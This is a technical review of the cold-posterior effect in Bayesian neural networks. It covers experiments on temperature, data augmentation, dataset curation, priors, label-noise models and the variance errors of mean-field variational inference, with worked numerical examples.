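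To test out-of-distribution detection, Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked test images by the confidence of the averaged prediction. With CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. With photographs of house numbers, the figures were 0.881 and 0.853. Mahalanobis, a method built for this task, reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on house numbers, so accurate averaging alone did not produce the best detector.

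### Temperature and augmentation

To check whether a lower temperature would beat T = 1 on the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, with 40 networks at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, while colder posteriors had slightly better calibration error. This contradicts the original text result, where the best temperature was between 0.01 and 0.2.

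They did not repeat the sweep on CIFAR-10 with HMC. Instead they took Wenzel and colleagues' SG-MCMC code and switched augmentation and batch normalisation on and off:

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
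| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

With augmentation, cooling raised accuracy by about four points. Without it, cooling lowered accuracy by two to three points and made the NLL worse. The type of normalisation did not change this pattern. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that augmented images act as extra data, which would justify a sharper posterior. They ran only one chain per cell and tested two temperatures, but the changes are large and consistent.

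The two groups also disagree about Wenzel and colleagues' "clean likelihood" experiment, which used a ResNet-20 without augmentation or batch normalisation. Wenzel and colleagues wrote that the cold posterior effect remained, because the best accuracy came at T = 0.019. Izmailov and colleagues wrote that T = 1 was near-optimal and that the effect had disappeared.

The disagreement is partly about how large a gain has to be to count. Cooling raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, more than three standard errors over the three runs, but NLL was tied. The accuracy gain is probably exaggerated, because the temperature of 0.019 was chosen as the best of many on the test set. With augmentation, as the table above shows, cooling raised accuracy by about five times as much and reduced NLL by a quarter.

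The two papers also report different accuracies for the same combination of filter response normalisation and no augmentation. At T = 1, Izmailov and colleagues got 84.3%, almost three points less than Wenzel and colleagues, and they found that cooling did harm. They tested T = 0.1, well above the original optimum of 0.019, so accuracy could in principle fall and then recover at lower temperatures. Augmentation probably accounts for most of the effect on CIFAR-10, but a small gain in accuracy from cooling may remain without it.

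Removing data augmentation is not enough to eliminate the cold-posterior effect when the averaging is crude. Cheng and colleagues left augmentation out because it can contribute to the effect, and still found a pronounced effect with mean-field variational inference (MFVI).

### How much the choice of prior mattered

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the Gaussian prior's variance, running one chain of 40 networks for each value on both tasks. A very small variance hurt performance by regularising the network too strongly. Larger variances worked well over a wide range, and every variance they tried performed better than SGD. Wenzel and colleagues had found that no variance removed the cold-posterior effect, but their runs used augmentation. If augmentation caused the effect, the two results are compatible.

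In Izmailov and colleagues' explanation, large weights produce extreme outputs, so networks drawn from a prior with a large variance tend to be very confident. A flexible network can fit the training labels while staying that confident, so the data do not reduce its confidence. Past some point, increasing the variance hardly changes the probabilities because they are already near 0 or 1.

The average can still be well calibrated even if every member is overconfident. Suppose 80 of 100 sampled networks give the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other 20 give it 0.01. The average is 0.794. If a wider prior pushes these probabilities to 0.9999 and 0.0001, the average becomes 0.800. The NLL of each wrong member doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the average barely changes. Izmailov and colleagues examined eight test images, and on some of them the chain moved back and forth between probabilities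 near 1 and near 0 for the correct label. They offer this as a possible explanation, which the eight images only illustrate.

Later work helps to explain why the posterior takes its scale from the prior. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, studied small networks with up to 10 million posterior samples. Their simplest case is a linear network with M hidden units, whose output is the sum of M products of two weights, multiplied by the input. If the data fix this sum at β and the prior variance is τ², then:

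- each weight has a posterior variance of τ², plus a correction that shrinks like 1/M²
- the two weights in each product have a covariance of β/M.

With β = 1 and 100 hidden units, each covariance is only 0.01, but they sum to the required slope of 1. The data determine the function almost completely, while each weight on its own looks like a draw from the prior. Kobialka and colleagues call this *prior conformity*, and they recommend the isotropic Gaussian, partly because it respects the network's symmetries. Their argument is about the shape of the posterior and does not show that a Gaussian predicts better than other priors.

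Izmailov and colleagues did compare predictions under three shapes of prior, on the film reviews with 80 networks from one chain each:

| Prior on each weight | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1/40 | 0.866 | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians, variances 1/40 and 1/160 | 0.863 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic, variance 1/40 | 0.869 | 0.304 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior did slightly better on every score. It has heavier tails than the Gaussian, so it allows a few large weights more readily. But the differences are too small to rank the priors. With the usual 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this table. All three priors treat the weights as independent, with mean zero and similar scales, so they cover a narrow range of alternatives.

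Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the prior over weights in determining which functions a network favours. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because these experiments varied the prior and kept each task's architecture fixed.

### Corrupted images

On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had the lowest accuracy in the table, level with a single SGD network and eight points below SGLD. When the corruption was severe, one SGD network beat the HMC ensemble. These results are poor even though researchers often recommend Bayesian averaging for data that differ from the training set.

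Izmailov and colleagues traced the problem to the individual networks. At T = 1, HMC samples networks that fit the training data less closely than an SGD solution does, so each is worse on its own. Averaging more than makes up for this on clean images but not on corrupted ones. They reproduced the pattern with a small network on handwritten digits. All methods did about equally well on clean digits, but with heavy noise added to the test images, a single SGD network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single HMC sample only about 20%.

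Lowering the HMC temperature to 0.001 closed the gap to SGD, but changing the prior's scale did not. So a cold posterior can help even when the averaging is nearly exact, at least for inputs unlike the training data. Izmailov, Wilson and their colleagues expected the same on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but did not test it. Izmailov and Wilson later worked with other colleagues to design priors to fix the poor performance on such inputs.

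They also suggest that when approximate Bayesian methods do well on corrupted data, it may be because they approximate the posterior poorly. The table supports this only loosely. All three SG-MCMC versions were more robust than HMC, but the least robust of them also agreed with HMC least often on clean images.

### Cheaper samplers in 2025 and 2026

Newer samplers need far less computation than the 2021 runs and work on much larger networks. Experiments with them confirm that averaging over posterior samples can beat a deep ensemble on ordinary test data. These experiments mainly compare samplers, not temperatures or priors, so the evidence against the cold-posterior effect still comes mostly from the HMC study.

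*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) uses a particle that moves at constant speed, so the gradient changes only its direction. Each chain starts from a trained network, which avoids a long search for a good region. The method drops the accept-or-reject step because keeping the acceptance rate steady would require smaller step sizes as the number of weights grows. It limits the resulting error by monitoring the total energy, which would stay constant if the simulation were exact.

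A chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradients each, or 120,000 passes through the data, compared with about 20 million for one of the CIFAR-10 HMC chains. The method was up to ten times faster than NUTS, a self-tuning form of HMC, and its predictions were as good or better. The default prior was N(0, I), which Wenzel and colleagues had blamed for the cold posterior effect. However, the networks were modest in size, and the authors left the prior's influence for other work.

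Computing gradients on the full dataset is still impractical for large problems. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to small batches. Batch noise biases the samples because it is stronger in some directions than others, so the adapted sampler rescales the gradient to even out the noise. It also rejects any step with an unusually large energy error. Without such safeguards, the sampler diverged on a network with 428,000 weights.

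On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 of 11.2 million weights, the new sampler reached 91.35% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 89.95% and 0.155 for a deep ensemble. An older SG-MCMC method with cyclical steps did equally well (91.40% and 0.126). On a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the new sampler beat the ensemble by less than half a point, and the older SG-MCMC methods were less accurate than the ensemble. The new sampler is a good approximation, but the paper acknowledges that some bias remains, so these results are weaker evidence about the exact posterior than HMC's.

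Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, go through the small batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error they introduce. Sampling takes only twice as much compute as training, and four chains started near the same trained network gave R-hat values close to 1. On clothing, face and chest X-ray images, the averaged predictions were slightly more accurate than those of ensembles of the same size and much better calibrated.

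However, these chains sample a modified posterior. Paulin and colleagues multiply the ordinary posterior by a narrow Gaussian centred on the trained weights, which confines each chain to the neighbourhood of one solution. The good R-hat values therefore show that the chains cover that neighbourhood, and the good scores come from a distribution narrower around each solution than the Bayesian posterior at T = 1. In their tests on clothing images, two SG-MCMC methods that targeted the whole posterior did worse with the same number of passes through the data, perhaps only because the runs were too short to explore it.

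## Can data augmentation or the likelihood explain the effect instead?

Wenzel and colleagues doubted that the likelihood caused the cold-posterior effect. Several groups have since argued that the usual likelihood gives each training label too little weight. They attribute this to the way samplers handle augmented images, the selection of images with clear labels, or a built-in assumption that labels are noisy. On this view, lowering the temperature gives the labels the weight they should have had.

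### How much evidence is an augmented image?

Suppose augmentation turns one photograph of an otter into 100 flipped and cropped copies. The usual likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the labels, which is correct only if the labels are independent given the images and weights. But someone labelled the original photograph once, and training attaches that label to every copy. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, point out that independent labels would require a separate annotator for each copy. Counting each copy as an observation would also make the number of observations arbitrary, because a photograph has infinitely many slightly rotated versions. With infinitely many observations, the prior would have no influence.

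In practice, samplers make the opposite error. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out which distribution they target. Each time the sampler visits an image, it picks one of K augmentations t₁, …, t_K at random and computes the gradient for that copy. It then scales the total to the original number of images. On average, this is the gradient for the distribution

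p(θ) × ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ)^(1/K)

The K copies of an image together count as one observation, so each copy counts as 1/K of an observation. Compared with treating every copy as a separate observation, this tempers the likelihood at temperature K. Setting T = 1/K would cancel this tempering, but it overcounts the data when the copies are alike. If every augmentation returned the original image unchanged, T = 1/K would count a single label K times. The right temperature is therefore between 1/K and 1.

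Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the exact value for a simple problem. The task is to estimate an unknown mean from measurements with variance σ². Augmentation makes B copies of each measurement and adds fresh noise with variance s² to each copy. Copies of the same measurement share its original error, so they are correlated. If we ignore this and treat them as independent, the tempered likelihood gives exactly the correct posterior at

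T* = (s² + Bσ²) / (s² + σ²)

With σ² = 1, s² = 0.25 and B = 100, T* is 80.2. The 100 copies carry as much information as 100/80.2 ≈ 1.25 independent copies. Because each copy is noisier than the original measurement, that is about as much as the original provides.

This temperature is far above 1, so the posterior looks hot, but that depends on how we count the data. The formula counts the copies as 100 observations, which gives them too much weight, so the likelihood needs softening. SG-MCMC samplers count them as one, which divides the temperature by 100 and gives 0.80, so the same posterior is cold under this convention.

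For a neural network, the correlation between the errors of two copies is σ²/(σ² + var(δ)), where σ² here is the label noise and δ is the change in the true function's output when the input is augmented. If the function ignores the augmentation, the correlation is 1, the copies add no information, and T = 1 is correct given how the sampler counts the data. As the output changes more under augmentation, the copies carry more information and the best temperature falls.

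Bachmann and colleagues tested this prediction with a ResNet-20 and a version of it that is nearly insensitive to flips and quarter-turn rotations. Adding quarter turns to the usual flips and crops markedly lowered the best temperature for the ordinary network but hardly changed it for the insensitive one. In another test, an even less sensitive network trained with flips and quarter turns did almost as well at the ordinary Bayesian setting as at its best temperature. Adding random 10-degree rotations, to which this network was sensitive, moved its best temperature well away from that setting.

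Kapoor and colleagues varied the augmentation policy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The best temperature for test NLL was:

- 1 with horizontal or vertical flips alone, where K = 2
- between 0.01 and 0.1 with random crops, where K is about 100
- 0.0001 or lower with AugMix, a policy that mixes many kinds of distortion.

This graded pattern is stronger evidence than the comparison with and without augmentation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, because a bad prior would not obviously make the best temperature vary with the augmentation policy.

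### A valid likelihood does not remove the effect

Averaging log-probabilities over augmented copies does not give a proper likelihood, because the resulting class probabilities need not sum to 1. In the earlier example, a network gave the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one crop and 0.1 on another, which training treats as 0.3. If there are only two classes, the wrong class also gets 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The total is 1 when the network gives the same probabilities on both crops, so the missing probability depends on the weights, as it does for a cold likelihood.

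Nabarro and colleagues built likelihoods without this defect by making the average over augmentations part of the model. The prediction for an image is the average of the network's outputs on its augmented copies, and the image's label counts once. They averaged either the probabilities or the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. For example, if two copies have logits of (10, −10) and (−1, 1), averaging the logits gives the first class a probability of 0.9999, while averaging the probabilities gives it 0.56.

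Computing the exact average over all possible crops is infeasible, so one version of the model sampled eight augmentations at each step, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Another version fixed eight augmentations before training, which makes the likelihood exact. The group then ran SG-MCMC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 and drew 300 networks at each temperature.

Without augmentation, cooling made little difference. With the valid likelihoods, cooling still helped in three of the four versions. The fourth, which averaged logits over fixed augmentations, predicted much worse than the others. The best result came from averaging probabilities over random augmentations at T = 0.001.

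Nabarro and colleagues concluded that the effect is not an artefact of an invalid likelihood. They suggested instead that its absence without augmentation is the artefact. Augmentation improves predictions so much that the model without it is probably wrong, and the best temperature for a wrong model has little bearing on what explains the effect.

Two groups disagree with this reading. Bachmann and colleagues object that the model treats the augmented copies as the hidden source of the original image, when the copies were made from the original. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since nobody labels an image by considering all its possible crops. They argue that a model's need for tempering is a sign that the model is wrong.

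The experiment rules out one simple explanation, that the effect comes only from probabilities that fail to sum to 1. It doesn't test whether a label should count for more than one ordinary observation, because all of these models count each label as one.

### Curated datasets

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, gives a reason why one label might count for more. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that including a doubtful image was worse than leaving out a good one, and the makers of ImageNet required several labellers to agree. Aitchison's simplified model shows each image to S labellers, who answer independently. If all of them choose the same class, the image enters the dataset with that label. Otherwise it is thrown away. The probability that an image enters with label y is then

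P(Y = y | x, θ) = p(y | x, θ)^S

where p(y | x, θ) is the probability that one labeller chooses y. This is the tempered likelihood with T = 1/S.

The model also provides an answer to Wenzel and colleagues' objection that a cold likelihood needs an extra class that never occurs. In the model, this class contains the images on which labellers disagree, which are left out of the published dataset. In Wenzel and colleagues' example with class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 0.5, the missing probability is 0.18, exactly the probability that two labellers disagree.

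The match with practice is only approximate. A full treatment would include a term for the discarded images, which nobody can compute without knowing what those images were. If the test images were selected the same way, the predictions should be conditional on the labellers agreeing, but standard practice uses the single-labeller probabilities. Aitchison therefore did not expect the best temperature to equal 1/S exactly.

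In simulations with 50 data points, Aitchison found that the best temperature stayed close to 1 when predictions were scored with the correct likelihood, including the discarded points, even if training had ignored those points. The best temperature fell as S grew only when both training and testing left them out, as standard benchmarks do. In this account, part of the benefit of cooling therefore comes from test images that are easier than uncurated images.

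Aitchison then ran three experiments on real images, all with SG-MCMC and a ResNet-18:

- *Galaxy photographs.* About 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. One dataset took 12,500 galaxies at random, and the other took the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Cooling cut the test error and NLL by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set, but changed them by only about 20% on the random set. Both sets used random rotations as augmentation, which may explain the remaining effect on the random one.
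- *Fifty labels per image.* CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Training on these 10,000 images with one label each gave a large cold-posterior effect, which nearly vanished with all 50 labels.
- *Noisy labels.* Replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones shrank the effect and eventually reversed it.

The galaxy experiment is the most informative, because only the selection of images differed. The CIFAR-10H result was nearly guaranteed, because fifty labels per image make the likelihood 50 times stronger, which is almost the same as cooling it, as Aitchison acknowledges. He replies that a Bayesian should condition on all the labels, and that doing so removes the need for cooling. The noise experiment fits the curation theory, but it fits any theory in which the standard model assumes more label noise than the data contain equally well.

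Curation also cannot fully explain the effect, because the effect nearly disappears on the full CIFAR-10 dataset without augmentation, even though the dataset is just as curated.

### Classifiers that expect noisy labels

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, start from the belief that two people would almost certainly give a benchmark image, such as a handwritten 7, the same label. A Bayesian classifier may assume much less agreement.

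To avoid errors from sampling the weights of a finite network, they replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that matches a neural network with infinitely wide layers. In a two-class example, after seeing one label for an input, the model gave a 2% chance that a second label would differ. Cooling to T = 0.01 reduced this to about 0.4%. A Gaussian process trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images also had better accuracy and NLL at temperatures below 1, so the effect does not depend on those sampling errors.

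In regression, the connection is exact. Cooling a Gaussian process to temperature T gives the same posterior as applying Bayes' rule with both the prior variance and the assumed noise variance multiplied by T. In the one-weight example, ordinary Bayesian updating with both variances cut from 1 to 0.1 gives the same posterior as cooling to T = 0.1.

Adlam and colleagues then generated 100 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. T = 1 gave the best NLL when the model assumed the correct noise. The best temperature was below 1 when the model assumed a standard deviation of 1, and above 1 when it assumed 0.01. The prior over functions was correct in all three cases, so a wrong noise level alone can produce a cold-posterior effect, even with exact inference.

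Unlike a regression model, a standard classifier has no noise level that one can set, so Kapoor and colleagues calculated the noise level it assumes. They used the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities whose parameters act like counts of labels seen so far. If all lists of probabilities for an image with C possible classes are equally likely beforehand, each class starts with a count of 1. One observed label raises the count of its class to 2, so the expected probability of that class is 2/(C + 1). A tempered likelihood adds 1/T instead of 1, so the expected probability becomes (1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T).

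| Temperature | Expected probability of the observed label, 10 classes | The same, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 50.5% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 91% |

At T = 1 with 100 classes, the model gives a label it has already seen an expected probability of only 2%. This calculation exaggerates the problem for real networks because it treats each image separately, whereas a network shares its weights across images and can use one image to learn about another. It still shows why a single label may be weak evidence when there are many classes.

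Kapoor and colleagues also proposed a fix that doesn't change the temperature. Their *noisy Dirichlet* model starts every class with a small count α instead of 1. With 100 classes and α = 0.01, the expected probability of the observed label is again 50.5%. Formally, the model keeps the standard likelihood and changes only the prior, which now favours networks that are confident about *some* class on each training image.

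On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard classifier was most accurate at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. When the researchers added wrong labels, the best values of T and α changed with the amount of noise, as we would expect if both settings express a belief about label quality.

### Testing the causes separately

Each of these explanations predicts a different result when the data change. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) relied on these differences to test the explanations one at a time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used Wenzel and colleagues' sampler, a ResNet-20 and the prior N(0, I).

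To vary curation, they trained a network to act as a labeller, drew S labels for each image from its predicted probabilities, and kept the images on which all S labels agreed. To vary the influence of the prior, they trained on random subsets of different sizes, since the prior has more influence when there are fewer images. Random subsets are as curated as the full set, so if curation alone caused the effect, the best temperature would be the same at every size.

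| Data | Cold-posterior effect? |
|---|---|
| Full SVHN or CIFAR-10, no augmentation | No, T = 1 is close to the best |
| With augmentation | Yes |
| Artificial curation of the training set only | No |
| Artificial curation of training and test sets | Yes |
| Random subsets of SVHN (4,096 to 32,768 images), no augmentation | Yes, and stronger for smaller subsets |

Any one of the three changes can therefore produce the effect, and Noci and colleagues doubt that there is a single cause or a simple fix. The two curation rows match Aitchison's simulations, in which the test set also had to be curated.

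The subset experiment is the best evidence in this group that the prior is bad. Every subset received the same number of gradient updates, to guard against sampling differences. The same pattern appeared in a toy problem with two overlapping clouds of points, where the best boundary is a straight line. A small network sampled with full-batch gradients had a more complicated boundary at T = 1 than at T = 0.01, and cooling helped more when there were fewer points.

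Kapoor and colleagues suggest that on very small datasets the posterior stays too wide in some directions of weight space. But the posterior keeps the shape of the prior in directions that the data do not determine, so under this explanation too, much of the effect comes from the prior. A more serious limitation is that the subset runs used a prior variance of 1, while the accurate HMC runs on CIFAR-10 used 1/5. A narrower Gaussian might have reduced the effect.

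### Underfitting as the common factor

In all the explanations so far, the sampled networks fit the training labels too loosely at T = 1. *If There Is No Underfitting, There Is No Cold Posterior Effect* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the effect requires such underfitting.

Let L(θ) be the log-likelihood of the training labels, and let the tempered-likelihood posterior be proportional to p(θ) exp(L(θ)/T). As 1/T increases, the average of L over this posterior rises at a rate equal to the variance of L. A variance is never negative, so cooling the likelihood never worsens the sampled networks' average fit to the training data. If cooling improves their fit to both the training data and new data, the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning that another distribution over the weights fits both better. If all the sampled networks fit the training labels equally well, the variance is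 zero and a slight change in temperature has no effect.

This result narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify the cause, because a likelihood that undercounts labels and a prior that favours functions unlike the true one both lead to underfitting. It also explains why a wrong model can do best at a temperature above 1, since a looser fit helps if the posterior overfits.

### A prior that favours confident networks

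If the problem is that networks at T = 1 are too unsure of their training labels, a prior could fix it directly. The noisy Dirichlet model was meant to do this, but Marek, Paige and Izmailov found two problems with it in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*.

The exact Dirichlet prior over class probabilities does not work as a prior over weights. With α below 1, its density grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Increasing a single bias in the last layer indefinitely pushes a probability towards zero, so the density has infinite total mass and no sampler can draw from it. Kapoor and colleagues had avoided this problem with a Gaussian approximation, but the approximation changes the likelihood as well as the prior. When Marek and colleagues separated the two parts, neither one alone matched the accuracy of a cold posterior.

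Their remedy, *DirClip*, stops the density from growing once a log-probability falls below a fixed value v, such as −10 or −50. For each training image, the log-prior gains the term

(α − 1) × Σₖ max(log ŷₖ, v)

where ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k. They multiply this by an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights and keep the standard likelihood at T = 1. With α = 1 the extra term is zero. Lower values of α reward networks that give some classes very low probabilities.

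On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, lowering α raised a ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the cold posterior's. This shows that a Bayesian network can reach high accuracy on augmented images without tempering. The method has serious practical drawbacks, however:

- *Starting point.* From random starting weights, sampling works only for α above about 0.8. Below that, the prior can pull an image towards whichever wrong class the untrained network happens to prefer, and accuracy drops to 10%, the level of guessing. Marek and colleagues had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly.
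- *Test likelihood.* Single networks sampled with v = −50 can be extremely confident and wrong. They gave the correct class a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images, while networks from the cold posterior never did. Averaging fixes this only slowly, and DirClip needed about 200 networks to reach an NLL that the cold posterior reached with about 20.
- *What it rewards.* A low probability for one class is different from confidence in another. With three classes, DirClip at α = 0.01 gives about 300 times more density to an almost exact tie between two classes, with the third near zero, than to a 99% prediction.

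They also proposed a *confidence prior*, which rewards confidence directly and is proportional to the largest predicted probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. When the network's top class is correct, multiplying this prior by the ordinary likelihood gives exactly the cold likelihood. But the resulting posterior has so many local peaks that their samplers got stuck, so the prior serves mainly as a theoretical interpretation of cold posteriors.

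### Can we tell a bad prior from a bad likelihood?

The posterior depends only on the product of the prior and the likelihood, so moving a factor from one to the other leaves it unchanged. For example, tempering class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 0.5 squares them to 0.81 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.82, gives a proper likelihood of about 0.988 and 0.012, and the factor of 0.82 can go into the prior. For a network that gives 0.5 to each class, the factor is 0.5, so the new prior favours confident networks.

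This is one way to understand the claim in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a different prior and likelihood. In Aitchison's model, the same 0.82 is the probability that two labellers agree, so it belongs to the likelihood. The posteriors are identical, so we cannot tell from the sampled weights alone which description is right.

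The descriptions can lead to different predictions for new data. If the test images went through the same selection as the training images, the predicted probability of the first class is 0.988 under Aitchison's model, but if they are uncurated and have one label each, the right prediction is 0.9. Testing the same posterior on curated and uncurated images would therefore help to separate a claim about how people chose the data from a claim about which networks are plausible.

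Dataset size also helps distinguish a fault in the prior from a fault in the likelihood. The influence of a Gaussian prior on the weights fades as data accumulate, but a correction to the likelihood applies to every image, so its influence doesn't fade. By this test, the effect on full-sized datasets with augmentation looks like a fault in the likelihood, and the effect on small subsets without augmentation looks like a fault in the prior.

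DirClip and the confidence prior are formally priors because they do not use the labels. But they contribute one factor per training image, so they behave more like corrections to the likelihood. Their success is weak evidence that the Gaussian prior on the weights caused the effect. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, varying the scale of that Gaussian barely changed how confident the trained networks were at T = 1.

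## How much of the effect comes from approximate inference?

Cooling can improve predictions even when the prior and the likelihood are both correct, if the method that approximates the posterior makes the predictions too uncertain. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that mean-field variational inference (MFVI) does this in linear regression, on inputs that resemble the training data. This is surprising because MFVI has a reputation for overconfidence. In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023), Margossian and Saul had proved that independent Gaussians fitted to a correlated Gaussian always underestimate the variance of each weight. Both results hold because the variance of a prediction also depends on the correlations between weights, which MFVI ignores.

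### A worked example with two weights

Suppose the model is y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise, with noise variance 1 and a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and all 50 training inputs equal (1, 1). The data determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ quite precisely but contain no information about the difference θ₁ − θ₂. The posterior precision matrix has 51 on the diagonal and 50 off it. Inverting it gives a variance of 51/101 (about 0.505) for each weight and a correlation of −50/51 (about −0.98) between them.

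If one weight is too high, the other is almost certainly too low by about the same amount, so the errors nearly cancel in the sum. The exact variance of the prediction at (1, 1), excluding noise, is only 2/101, or about 0.020.

MFVI treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent this cancellation. It gives each weight the variance it would have if the other weight were known exactly, which is 1/51, or about 0.020. This is 26 times smaller than the weight's true variance. But without the cancellation, the two variances add, so the prediction at (1, 1) has variance 2/51, or 0.039, about twice the exact value.

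| Test input | Exact variance | MFVI, T = 1 | MFVI, T = 51/101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), same as the training data | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| (1, 0) | 0.505 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| (1, −1), a direction with no data | 2 | 0.039 | 0.020 |

Cooling the whole posterior multiplies every MFVI variance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. At T = 51/101, or about 0.5, the prediction at (1, 1) has exactly the right variance. But at (1, −1), the MFVI variance was already 51 times too small, and cooling makes it 101 times too small. Correcting the variance there would take a warm posterior with T = 51.

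A narrower prior can reduce the variance as cooling does, but it also changes the fitted mean. If we raise the prior precision from 1 to 51, each MFVI variance becomes 1/(51 + 50) = 1/101, and the prediction at (1, 1) again has a variance of 2/101. If the labels average 3, the original prior gives a prediction of 2.97, with or without cooling, while the narrower prior gives 1.99, which is a third lower. Someone who looked only at the error bars might conclude that the original prior was too wide, although it was correct and the error came from the approximation.

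Tempering the likelihood alone also works here. At T = 0.5 it gives the right variance and a prediction of 2.99, slightly too close to the average label. The shift is small because 50 observations outweigh the prior, but would be larger with less data. Odgers and colleagues prefer the cold posterior for this purpose because it keeps the mean exactly right. If the cause is a wrong likelihood or prior, they recommend the tempered likelihood.

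### The general theorem

Suppose there are P weights and N training inputs, with prior precision α and noise variance σ². Let Σ be the covariance of the exact posterior and S the diagonal covariance from MFVI. Both posteriors have the same mean, so their predictions at an input x differ only in variance, which is xᵀΣx for the exact posterior and xᵀSx for MFVI. By the theorem, xᵀSx is on average at least as large as xᵀΣx over the training inputs.

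The proof is short. The exact precision matrix is Σ⁻¹ = XᵀX/σ² + αI, where the rows of X are the training inputs. For any matrix A, the average of xᵀAx over those inputs is therefore (σ²/N) times the trace of (Σ⁻¹ − αI)A. The trace of Σ⁻¹Σ is P. The trace of Σ⁻¹S is also P, because each MFVI variance is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

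average excess variance = (σ²α/N) × (trace of Σ − trace of S)

The bracket is the total amount by which MFVI underestimates the variances of the weights, and it is never negative. MFVI's overestimate on the training inputs is therefore proportional to this underestimate. In the two-weight example the formula gives (1/50) × (1.010 − 0.039) = 0.019, which is the gap between 0.039 and 0.020.

The theorem concerns an average, so MFVI can still be overconfident at some individual training inputs. Along the direction in which the inputs vary most, its variance is never too small. Odgers and colleagues also show that the ratios of MFVI variance to exact variance along the principal axes of the exact posterior always average 1 (in the example, they are 1.98 and 0.02). So when many directions have too little variance, a few must have far too much. If test inputs are equally likely to come from every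 direction, MFVI underestimates the variance on average, as is commonly said.

Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, give a second proof of the theorem and extend it to approximations that represent some of the correlations with a low-rank plus diagonal covariance. A purely low-rank covariance has almost no variance in most directions and underestimates, rather than overestimates, the variance on the training inputs, so the direction of the error depends on the form of the approximation. When practitioners also learn the noise and signal strength by maximising the ELBO, the error affects those settings too. Harvey and colleagues expect these problems to ease as the dataset grows, and their simulations support this.

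### More weights than the data can determine

With two weights, the error is only a factor of two. It grows when we add weights without adding information. Suppose each of the 50 inputs has P equal entries, scaled so that its squared length stays at 2. The exact posterior then makes the same prediction for every P, but MFVI does not:

| Number of weights P | Exact variance | MFVI variance at T = 1 | Temperature that corrects it |
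|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| 1,024 | 0.020 | 1.82 | 0.011 |

The variance is 2 before any data, so MFVI with 1,024 weights has barely reduced the uncertainty. Even if we knew 1,023 of the weights exactly, we would learn little about the last one from the data, because it contributes so little to each prediction. MFVI therefore keeps each weight's variance close to its prior value, and the independent errors add up to nearly as much uncertainty as under the prior.

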